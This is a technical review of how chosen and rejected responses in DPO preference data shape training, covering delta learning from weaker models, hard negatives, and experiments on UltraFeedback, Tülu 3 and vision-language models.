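Two further theorems support the view that chosen quality comes first, but both have narrow conditions. One is the earlier no-coverage theorem, by which a training step cannot promote a response missing from the data if the model does not generalize from one response to another. For responses in the data, Pan and colleagues show that DPO promotes a response if it wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. At the first step the prediction is always 50%, so a mediocre response can gain probability because its rivals are worse.

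The other theorem covers fixed chosen responses paired with rejected responses that the current policy generates afresh. If $\beta$ is small, the weight in the gradient stays near one half, and the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT loss on the chosen responses, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In this setting DPO is close to SFT with a KL penalty, which is consistent with the two methods performing almost equally well in Pan and colleagues' tests. They add that the rejected responses improve along with the policy, so the gap narrows during training, but this doesn't do much harm. When the rejected responses are fixed and come from another model,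 however, the push away from them no longer averages out, and DPO can behave very differently from SFT.

### Changing one response at a time

To test their view, Pan and colleagues collected responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts from several sources and scored them with a Skywork reward model. For each prompt they kept five responses, ranked from best to worst. They then trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations, with three runs for each. The last column of the table averages the scores on IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA.

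| Chosen | Rejected | Average chosen score | Average reward margin | Length-controlled win rate | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
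| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

When the chosen response was always the best one, the win rate ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5 as the rejected response varied. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. But this also widened the reward margin from 3.64 to 7.61, so the second comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the margin.

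The best-over-low and low-over-worst datasets give a fairer test because their margins are similar (3.97 and 3.64) but the quality of their chosen responses is very different. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are 34.5% and 25.8%, respectively, so better chosen responses raised the win rate by almost nine points even with the gap nearly constant.

On the other four benchmarks, the effects of the chosen and rejected responses were closer in size. Improving the chosen response from low to best added almost 3 points, and worsening the rejected response from high to worst added about 2. High-over-worst pairs scored higher than best-over-high pairs, 70.4 to 69.1, despite their poorer chosen responses. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the quality of the rejected response changes, but on UltraFeedback the win rate, MMLU and IFEval all fell steadily as the rejected response improved.

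The pattern was similar but weaker on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2. The win rate ranged from 19.2 to 20.9 when only the rejected response changed, and from 15.2 to 20.9 when only the chosen one did. Training on any of the seven datasets lowered the IFEval score from its starting value of 74.3, and low-over-worst pairs lowered it the most, to 66.5.

Pan and colleagues also built UltraFeedback datasets with identical chosen responses and different rejected ones. When the chosen responses had an average score of −2.98, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, from 31.6 to 33.0. When the average was −3.56, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by only 0.8 points, from 28.4 to 29.2. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. It also raised the average score on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K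 by about 2 points, while widening the gap had almost no effect there.

These tests provide good evidence for improving the chosen response when the gap is already substantial, but they don't show what happens as the gap approaches zero. Quality is also measured by a reward model's score, so a "better" chosen response may partly be one written in a style that AlpacaEval 2's judge prefers.

### Learning from responses worse than the model's own

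Geng and colleagues first tested the gap with a feature that a program can count, the number of section headings in bold type. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 of them per response. They trained it on responses with fixed numbers of headings, using either SFT or DPO:

| Training data | Method | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 headings | SFT | 24.6 |
| 3 headings | SFT | 4.4 |
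| 2 headings | SFT | 2.9 |
| 3 chosen over 2 | DPO | 81.1 |
| 2 chosen over 3 | DPO | 1.1 |
| 3 chosen over 3 | DPO | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings the model wrote toward three. DPO with the same kind of response as the chosen one raised the number to 81. Neither response in the pair had as many headings as the model already wrote, so the model must have learned the direction of the difference between them and extrapolated beyond the data. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reversed the effect, and pairs without a gap had almost no effect.

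The result is also a practical counterexample to the no-coverage theorem, since the dataset contained no responses with dozens of headings. But training on the gap was risky, because it pushed the model toward more headings without setting a limit. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which no reader would want.

To test general quality, Geng and colleagues paired responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with responses from a 3B model in the same family, then used DPO to train the 8B model to prefer its own. The 8B model's average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO was small, but it came from chosen responses that were no better than what the model could already write.

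They also filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than Llama 3. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3B model fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO. In these tests, training helped only when it included the rejected responses, which is far from the case where DPO reduces to SFT.

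### Matching a much more expensive dataset

The largest test used the preference data for Tülu 3, a leading open model of 2024. Its developers had collected responses from 22 models, including GPT-4o and models with 70 billion parameters or more, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o's labels. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced all the responses. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. They did not use a judge. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

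| Preference data | Score of the chosen model | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The Qwen pairs matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). The recipe also worked with another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its developers' own preference data. Olmo 3's developers later used the idea. But Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that data from a single pair of generators consistently did worse than data from many models.

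The word "weak" needs some qualification here, because Qwen 2.5 3B is about as strong as Tulu-3-8B-SFT on average and scores much higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2). Tulu's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore come partly from imitating a model that is better at maths. The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models give clearer evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2 on grade-school maths, well below Tulu's 76.0, but training with its responses as the chosen ones raised Tulu's score to 79.8.

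Always choosing the larger model's response also worked about as well as using a judge's labels. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time. If GPT-4o were always right and the errors fell at random, the size-based labels would keep about 61% of the initial training signal. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 for the model trained on size-based labels. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, where the size-based labels led by 36.1 to 29.9. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and Geng and colleagues attribute its lower score there to the benchmark's length correction.

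### How large a gap is enough

Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale, and they took the average difference in score as the gap. The trained model's average performance rose until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same curve.

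Three of the 21 datasets did worse than this pattern predicts. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model helped less than their gap would suggest, perhaps because it was the only chosen model much weaker than Tulu. The two datasets that paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model left Tulu worse than before DPO. Both responses in these pairs were far better than Tulu's own and differed only slightly from each other. Tulu became less likely to produce either one during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching it to avoid good behavior. Developers could run into this problem if they assume that responses from two excellent models always make a good pair.

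To look at chosen quality separately, they compared the best results obtained with each chosen model. DPO's performance improved as the chosen model approached Tulu's level, but stronger models added little after that. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tulu, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. This comparison may put SFT at a disadvantage, because Tulu had already trained on responses from people and from models such as GPT-4o.

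### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can work in logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes according to a weighted sum of their features. The correct weights form a vector $\theta^*$, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its own weights and $\theta^*$. Two imperfect teachers label the points. The student trains to prefer the labels of the better teacher, with weights $\theta_c$, over those of the worse one, with weights $\theta_r$. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

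$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Each teacher may point far from $\theta^*$, but the better one points closer to it. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the better one therefore cancels the errors they share and leaves a component in the direction of $\theta^*$.

The difference also contains errors that the teachers don't share. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with $\theta^*$. Let $s$ measure how strongly the difference between the teachers reinforces the errors that the student already makes. The student begins to improve if

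$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

The left side is the useful signal and the right side is the harmful one. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $s$ is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the useful signal is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve the student.

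The useful signal shrinks as the student becomes more accurate. With the same two teachers and a student that is 95% accurate, the signal falls to 0.007, and a small overlap in errors can cancel it. Training for too long also does harm, because the student starts to learn the teachers' errors.

The proof explains how the effect can arise, but developers can't use it to predict whether a particular pair of language models will work. It uses a simpler loss, without DPO's reference model or the changing weights DPO puts on each pair. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated, whereas language models often learn from similar text and may share habits with the student. If the larger generator shows a bad habit more often than the smaller one, and the student has it too, training on the pairs will strengthen it.

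### Tests on reasoning and search

Later experiments extend the result to newer models. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on response pairs from weaker models, using the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K. In one combination, Qwen3 4B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 1.7B the rejected ones. The best single combination of generators raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points. Merging the updates from three separately trained versions, each based on a different combination, raised the gain to 6.8 points.

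The same approach required a different loss for agents that search for information in several steps. In preliminary runs, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%, so a useful gap in answer quality evidently doesn't preserve every other skill. Switching to ORPO, which adds an SFT term on the chosen responses, restored the original rate.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. One dataset used two weak reasoning models, with solutions from s1-7B preferred over those from s1-3B. The other paired correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the model worse, while SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions made it better. DPO improved the model by a similar amount with either dataset.

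They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and switched to stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B, for the chosen ones. A judge rated how well each reasoning step followed from the one before, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. Scores on science and coding rose, but mathematics scores hardly changed, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

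Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the wider gap. But Pan and colleagues ran an experiment with the same design, keeping the worst response as the rejected one, and they credit the chosen responses. In both experiments the chosen responses got better as the gap grew, so neither experiment alone can show which change was responsible.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the useful difference need not be in the final answer. They sampled solutions from Nemotron-4B and formed pairs with all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Before DPO, the model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. Correct-over-incorrect pairs gave the best result, 73.0%, and incorrect-over-incorrect pairs the worst, 71.9%. Even incorrect-over-correct pairs improved the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. However, if correct answers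 tend to come with better reasoning, incorrect-over-correct pairs should harm the model, so part of the gain may come from training on such solutions regardless of which one is preferred. A control with no gap, like the one in the headings experiment, would help to measure that part.

### How rejected responses can dominate the loss

*Rethinking DPO* argues that the rejected response can dominate training, which seems to contradict the claim that rejected responses matter little. The paper differentiates the loss with respect to the probability of each response. The size of the derivative is proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y_w)$ for the chosen response and $1/\pi_\theta(y_l)$ for the rejected one. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, a small change to the rejected response's probability affects the loss four times as much as an equal change to the chosen one's.

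Lowering the rejected response's probability can also increase the difference in log-ratios much more than raising the chosen response's probability. Raising the chosen response from 0.4 to almost 1 adds only about 0.9 to the difference, while lowering the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss does too, even if the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as its probability stays well above zero.

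The example exaggerates the limit on the chosen response. A typical response of a few hundred tokens starts with a tiny probability, so its logarithm can rise considerably. Still, *Rethinking DPO* observed the predicted behavior in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where both responses lost probability and the rejected one lost more. That run was extreme, with 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback.

The paper's remedy limits how much the loss can fall by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's, which can't fall to zero. With an equal mixture, the 0.5B model scored 27.2 on IFEval, compared with 25.3 under ordinary DPO, and a 7B model scored 74.3, compared with 72.7. These were single runs, but the results fit the idea that the rejected response can have too much influence.

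This is compatible with the experiments of Pan and colleagues, because rejected responses may cause much of the change during training even though replacing one poor response with another makes little difference to the result. For example, if the high, low and worst responses all share the same unhelpful habits, DPO can learn to avoid those habits from any of them.

### What could reconcile the two positions

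Both groups found that widening the gap brings little benefit once it is large enough. They may have worked in different parts of the range. The Qwen pairings included gaps close to zero, but the smallest average margin Pan and colleagues tested was 1.02, for the low-over-worst pairs from Open Assistant 2. The two studies used different scoring scales, so we can't tell whether 1.02 lies beyond the point where the Qwen results levelled off.

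The 400-sample experiment by Xiao and colleagues tested both narrow and wide gaps on the same scale. With the chosen response near $\mu+2\sigma$, moving the rejected one from $\mu+\sigma$ down to $\mu$ added 11.6 points, and moving it down by another $2\sigma$ added only 3.9. A developer who compared only the wider gaps would therefore think the rejected response matters much less than one who compared only the narrower gaps.

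The quality of the policy's own responses could also explain part of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most while it is below that level. Many of the UltraFeedback responses came from models released in 2023 or earlier, so the lower-ranked ones may have been worse than what Tulu-3-8B-SFT could write. Improving them would then have a large effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because replacing high-ranked chosen responses with the best ones still raised the win rate from 30.9 to 36.5.

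The choice of benchmark probably matters too. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where scores depend strongly on the quality of the chosen responses in both studies. When the chosen responses came from Qwen 3B instead of 1.5B, and the rejected ones from 1.5B instead of 0.5B, Tulu's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 15.8 to 36.1, but its average on the other ten benchmarks rose by only 2.5 points. The quality of the chosen responses therefore looks less important on an average of many knowledge and reasoning tests than on a chat benchmark.

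For a developer, this suggests first checking that the two responses differ clearly, then putting any remaining effort into improving the chosen response, especially if it is worse than what the policy already writes or if the goal is better chat. If no stronger model is available, pairs from two weaker models are worth testing.

A model can give better responses than another on average and still be worse in an important respect. Qwen 2.5 3B gives better answers overall than the 1.5B model, but it is easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. It scored 57.6 for jailbreak resistance, while the smaller model scored 71.1. After Tülu was trained on their pairs, its own score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that it learned this difference along with the useful ones. The direction of the gap can't be the only cause, because Tülu's score also fell, to 82.0,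 with the Llama pair, where the larger model was more resistant. The original Tülu 3 data lowered the score to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible.

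## Rejected responses that are nearly right

DPO can lower its loss through any difference between two responses, including differences that don't matter. If the rejected response is off topic or garbled, the policy can separate the pair by surface features alone, and the pair's weight in the gradient may shrink before the policy has learned anything about the substance. A hard negative resembles the chosen response in form (length, layout, vocabulary, order of steps) but is clearly worse in the property the developer wants to teach, so it leaves fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

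Suppose the prompt is "Three sandwiches cost 4 dollars each, with 10% off the total. How much change is left from 20 dollars?" The chosen response below follows a solution in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), while the two rejected responses are illustrations.

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen | 3 × 4 = 12. The discount is 1.20, so the total is 10.80. The change is 9.20. |
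| Easy rejected response | Sandwiches make a great lunch! Enjoy your meal. |
| Hard rejected response | 3 × 4 = 12. The discount is 1.20, so the total is 13.20. The change is 6.80. |

A policy could learn to avoid the easy response just by writing more numbers, but to avoid the hard one it has to learn to subtract a discount instead of adding it. The paper's method uses a verifier to find wrong solutions whose reasoning is mostly sound, like the hard one, instead of picking wrong solutions at random.

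Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, turn the two conditions into an algorithm. They train a small model to choose which of 15 ways of rewriting a web page to apply so that AI search engines quote it more. Each choice is a list of 15 on-off settings. For each page, they try up to 50 lists and score each one five times. The list with the best average becomes the chosen response if it does significantly better than leaving the page alone. The rejected response is the list that differs from the chosen one in the fewest settings, among those that do significantly worse than it.

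### Editing one error into a good answer

The most direct way to make a hard negative is to damage a good answer. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) have the model being trained rewrite a correct answer to include one type of error: a wrong fact or calculation, a flaw in the reasoning, or an invented detail. This needs no reward model, because the edit determines which response is worse. Their baseline selects its chosen and rejected responses from UltraFeedback by the best-with-random rule.

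| Model and test | Before training | Random lower-rated response | Edited-in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 42.4 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 47.2 | 46.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 36.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 28.0 | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 68.5 | 67.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 86.8 | 90.7 |

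The two mid-sized models scored 9 to 16 points higher on TruthfulQA when trained with edited errors than with random lower-rated responses, but Llama became worse at mathematics and reasoning. The TruthfulQA scores may also overstate the improvement in the model's own writing, because this version of the test compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers, which is close to what training on edited errors changes directly. Rao and colleagues used KTO, a loss that treats each response separately as good or bad, so their results are only indirect evidence about DPO.

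An edit can introduce a shortcut of its own. If the editor always deletes something, the policy can learn to prefer longer answers. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) deals with this in a task where a model compares two texts and extracts the clauses that overlap, conflict or appear in only one of them. Most of its rejected responses replace a correct item with a wrong one, so length is a poor guide to which response was rejected. The wrong item is also plausible. When the task is to find conflicts, for example, the replacement can be two clauses that cover the same subject without conflicting. If the procedure can't produce a valid rejected response, it drops the example.

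*MARD* (2026), a method for predicting how drugs interact, bases its edits on an audit of the model's mistakes after SFT, which found four recurring error patterns. The hard negatives reproduce these patterns by changing only the final answer and keeping the reasoning before it word for word.

### Making a small improvement to a weak answer

A developer can also create a pair by improving the policy's own response. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues sampled one response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then revised each response to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. They used the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

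In one example, a user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama's answer gives the number of restaurants in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the first number and keeps the outline, but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Such additions are common enough that the revisions are not really minimal. A revision differs from its original by 1,108 single-character edits on average, compared with 1,258 between two independent responses from Llama.

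D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the revisions with three other kinds of pair on the same prompts. The table shows the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored about 41 on both before training.

| Chosen over rejected | Shared tokens | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over Llama's original | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
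| Better over worse of two Llama responses | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo response over Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| Better over worse UltraFeedback response | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |

Comparing the first and third rows best isolates the effect of similarity. In both, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Llama the rejected one, but in the first row GPT-4 Turbo had to stay close to Llama's text. Under DPO, this constraint added 5.6 points in June and 8.2 in August. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that many differences between unrelated responses have nothing to do with quality, but the model learns from them anyway.

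Under DPO, however, the revisions did not beat pairs of Llama's own responses. They scored 3.5 points worse in June and about the same in August, and they gained only 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.0 for Llama's own pairs. The revisions lead only with APO-zero, a loss that explicitly pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. Under DPO, the implicit rewards of both responses rose early in training and then fell. The revisions are better than Llama's usual writing but unlikely to come from Llama, so training benefits more from a loss that reliably makes them more likely. All the figures in the table come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by test score, so they are optimistic for every method.

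### Sampling the mistakes that the policy already makes

No editor is needed if the policy produces near misses itself. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, borrow from research on search engines, which learn a lot from documents that look relevant but aren't. They rank possible rejected responses from easiest to hardest:

1. a response to an unrelated prompt
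2. a response to a different prompt of the same kind
3. a wrong answer to the right prompt, sampled at a high temperature
4. a wrong answer to the right prompt, sampled at a low temperature

A wrong answer sampled at a low temperature is one the model would often give, because the model mostly picks its most probable words. At a high temperature, more of the errors are accidents of random sampling.

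Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by training Mathstral-7B on GSM8K questions with three rounds of DPO, always using a correct answer as the chosen response. Accuracy rose with each step from the easiest kind of rejected response to the hardest. Few developers would consider the first two kinds, so the useful comparison is between wrong answers sampled at temperatures of 1 and 0.7. In a separate chat experiment, lowering the temperature helped until the responses became too alike, and then performance fell.

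Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, applied the same idea to speech recognition. They collected training recordings that their model had transcribed with a word error rate above 20%, and paired the correct transcript with the model's own as the rejected response. On TED talks, DPO lowered the error rate from 5.47% to 5.17%. SFT on the correct transcripts of such recordings instead raised it to 6.10%, so the benefit did not come just from training on difficult speech. They didn't try rejected transcripts that were more obviously wrong, so it is unclear how much the similarity between the paired transcripts contributed. They applied the DPO update at a quarter of its trained strength because the full update sometimes made the output less faithful.

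### Weighting harder responses more

Hard Preference Sampling, from Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, defines difficulty by reward instead of form. A rejected response is hard if its score is close to that of the best response. With $y_1$ as the best of $n$ responses and $r$ as the reward model's score, the method gives each rejected response a probability

$$q(y_i)=\frac{e^{\gamma r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=2}^{n}e^{\gamma r(x,y_j)}}$$

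and aims to minimize

$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)}+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}\big]}$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. With one rejected response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The constant $\gamma$ controls the preference for hard responses. For rejected responses with scores of 3, 2 and 0, $\gamma=1$ gives probabilities of 71%, 26% and 3.5%, while $\gamma=5$ gives the first response over 99%. Processing every response would be expensive, so Zou and colleagues draw just one rejected response per prompt from $q$.

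The Hard Preference Sampling study generated 100 responses per prompt and trained a Llama-3-8B SFT model. Its baseline was DPO on the best and worst responses, a typical easy pairing. On HH-RLHF, the average implicit reward margin on the labelled pairs was 2.72 with Hard Preference Sampling and 0.35 with DPO. A larger implicit margin doesn't necessarily mean better writing, since the responses the two models generated scored almost the same on two other measures. An external reward model gave them 0.430 with Hard Preference Sampling and 0.431 with DPO, and their word overlap with the preferred answers (BLEU) was 0.232 and 0.230, respectively.

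Direct comparisons were more favorable to the new model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acting as judge, preferred the new model's responses 58.7% of the time and DPO's 13.6%, with ties for the rest. Human raters gave the new model an average score of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82, but on only 30 questions.

Zou and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training. A negative $\gamma$ favors the lowest-scoring responses, so the model started with easy rejected responses and moved to hard ones. Because the gain may depend on that order, the experiment also isn't a pure test of hard against easy responses.

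### Changing the image instead of the answer

A model that describes images can learn to write plausible text without relying much on the image. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) keeps a good answer word for word and changes the image so that the answer becomes false. For example, if the answer describes the color of a person's outfit, the method covers the outfit. An object detector finds the item, and a red circle draws attention to the covered area. A vision-language model then checks whether the answer is false for the new image. If the answer is still true, the method covers a different object.

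LPOI also makes intermediate images with part of the object covered, and trains the model to find the answer less likely as more of the object disappears. With only the original and the fully covered image, $v_1$ and $v_2$, the loss for an answer $y$ is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v_1,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v_1,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v_2,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v_2,x)}\right)$$

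Since the text is identical on both sides, the policy can't use wording as a shortcut. LPOI adds this loss to ordinary DPO on text pairs. An earlier method, mDPO, similarly uses randomly cropped images, which may still contain the object. The table gives the percentage of responses on Object HalBench that mention an object missing from the image, so lower is better.

| Training | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Idefics2-8B |
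|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.3 | 6.3 |
| DPO on text pairs | 42.3 | 38.3 | 6.0 |
| With random crops (mDPO) | 30.7 | 33.3 | 7.3 |
| With the key object covered (LPOI) | 24.3 | 24.3 | 5.3 |

Covering the right object beat random cropping by 2 to 9 points. On another test, MMHalBench, the two methods tied for the smaller LLaVA model. Some of LPOI's advantage may come from its longer lists of images. With Idefics2, lists of five images gave the 5.3 in the table, but lists of three gave 7.3, the same as random crops. But in runs with half the data, lists of three gave 5.7 and random crops gave 8.7. It's therefore unclear from these experiments how much the choice of object contributes.

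### When the rejected response is just as good

The closer two responses are in quality, the more likely the label is to be wrong. Hard Preference Sampling runs this risk because it favors the rejected responses with the highest scores. If 100 responses have normally distributed scores and, as before, errors in the reward model cause half of the variance, the gap between the two highest scores is about $0.36\sigma$ on average, and the lower-scoring of the two is actually better about 40% of the time. Pairs of the top two would keep only a fifth of their initial training signal.

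Editing in an error avoids noisy scores, but a weak model may change a harmless detail and leave the answer correct. When the edit covers an object in an image, the surroundings may still reveal what the object was. LPOI's extra check is meant to catch this.

The significance tests that Sourirajan and colleagues use also reduce wrong labels but don't eliminate them. Each test has about a 5% chance of passing a list that is really no worse, and the algorithm may test dozens of lists for one page. It then takes the passing list closest to the chosen one, which may favor the lists most likely to have passed by luck.

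### What shared text does to the loss

If two responses begin with the same words, the policy gives those words the same probability in both, and they cancel out of the loss. With $k$ as the position of the first difference, the term inside $\sigma$ depends only on

$$\sum_{t\ge k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\sum_{t\ge k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}$$

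This focuses training on the error, as a hard negative should, but the pair gives no direct signal about anything before it. MARD's edited pairs can teach the model to draw the right conclusion from a given line of reasoning, but not to reason better. Sourirajan and colleagues found a related limit. When their pairs contained only lists of settings, DPO changed the visibility score from 24.12 after SFT to 23.92. When a larger model added an explanation to each list, so that the chosen and rejected responses also differed in their reasoning, DPO raised the score from 29.27 to 32.62.

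A pair that differs in only one token can also keep affecting training for too long. Suppose the correct and incorrect tokens start out equally likely, and training makes the correct one 150 times as likely as the incorrect one. At $\beta=0.1$, the difference in implicit reward is only 0.5, so the pair's gradient still has three quarters of its initial weight. Meanwhile, both tokens can lose probability to a third token.

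Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training on pairs of similar responses can make the chosen response much less likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. To identify the pairs responsible, they use a similarity score called CHES. They sum the model's internal vectors over the token positions in each response, giving $H_w$ for the chosen response and $H_l$ for the rejected one. The score is then $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$. In tests on UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost the most probability in the pairs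 with the highest scores, while the number of edits between the two texts did not predict how much they lost. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals, and it raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

A hard negative must be similar to the chosen response but clearly worse. Two polite refusals are similar, but neither is clearly worse, while a copy of a correct answer with one fact made false meets both conditions. Such a pair could still have a high CHES score because the two responses share most of their text, so developers who use edited pairs should check whether the chosen responses are losing probability during training.

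### Where near misses help and where a wide gap does better

Nearly right rejected responses gave the clearest gains on tasks where an error can be located and confirmed by something other than a general quality score. Errors edited into responses helped most with factual accuracy, and covering an object in an image helped a model describe what the image contained. Wrong answers sampled at a low temperature helped with arithmetic.

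The same approach should work for explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, because a developer can break one constraint and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Using rejected responses that are only better overall is no substitute, because they led to lower IFEval scores in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs.

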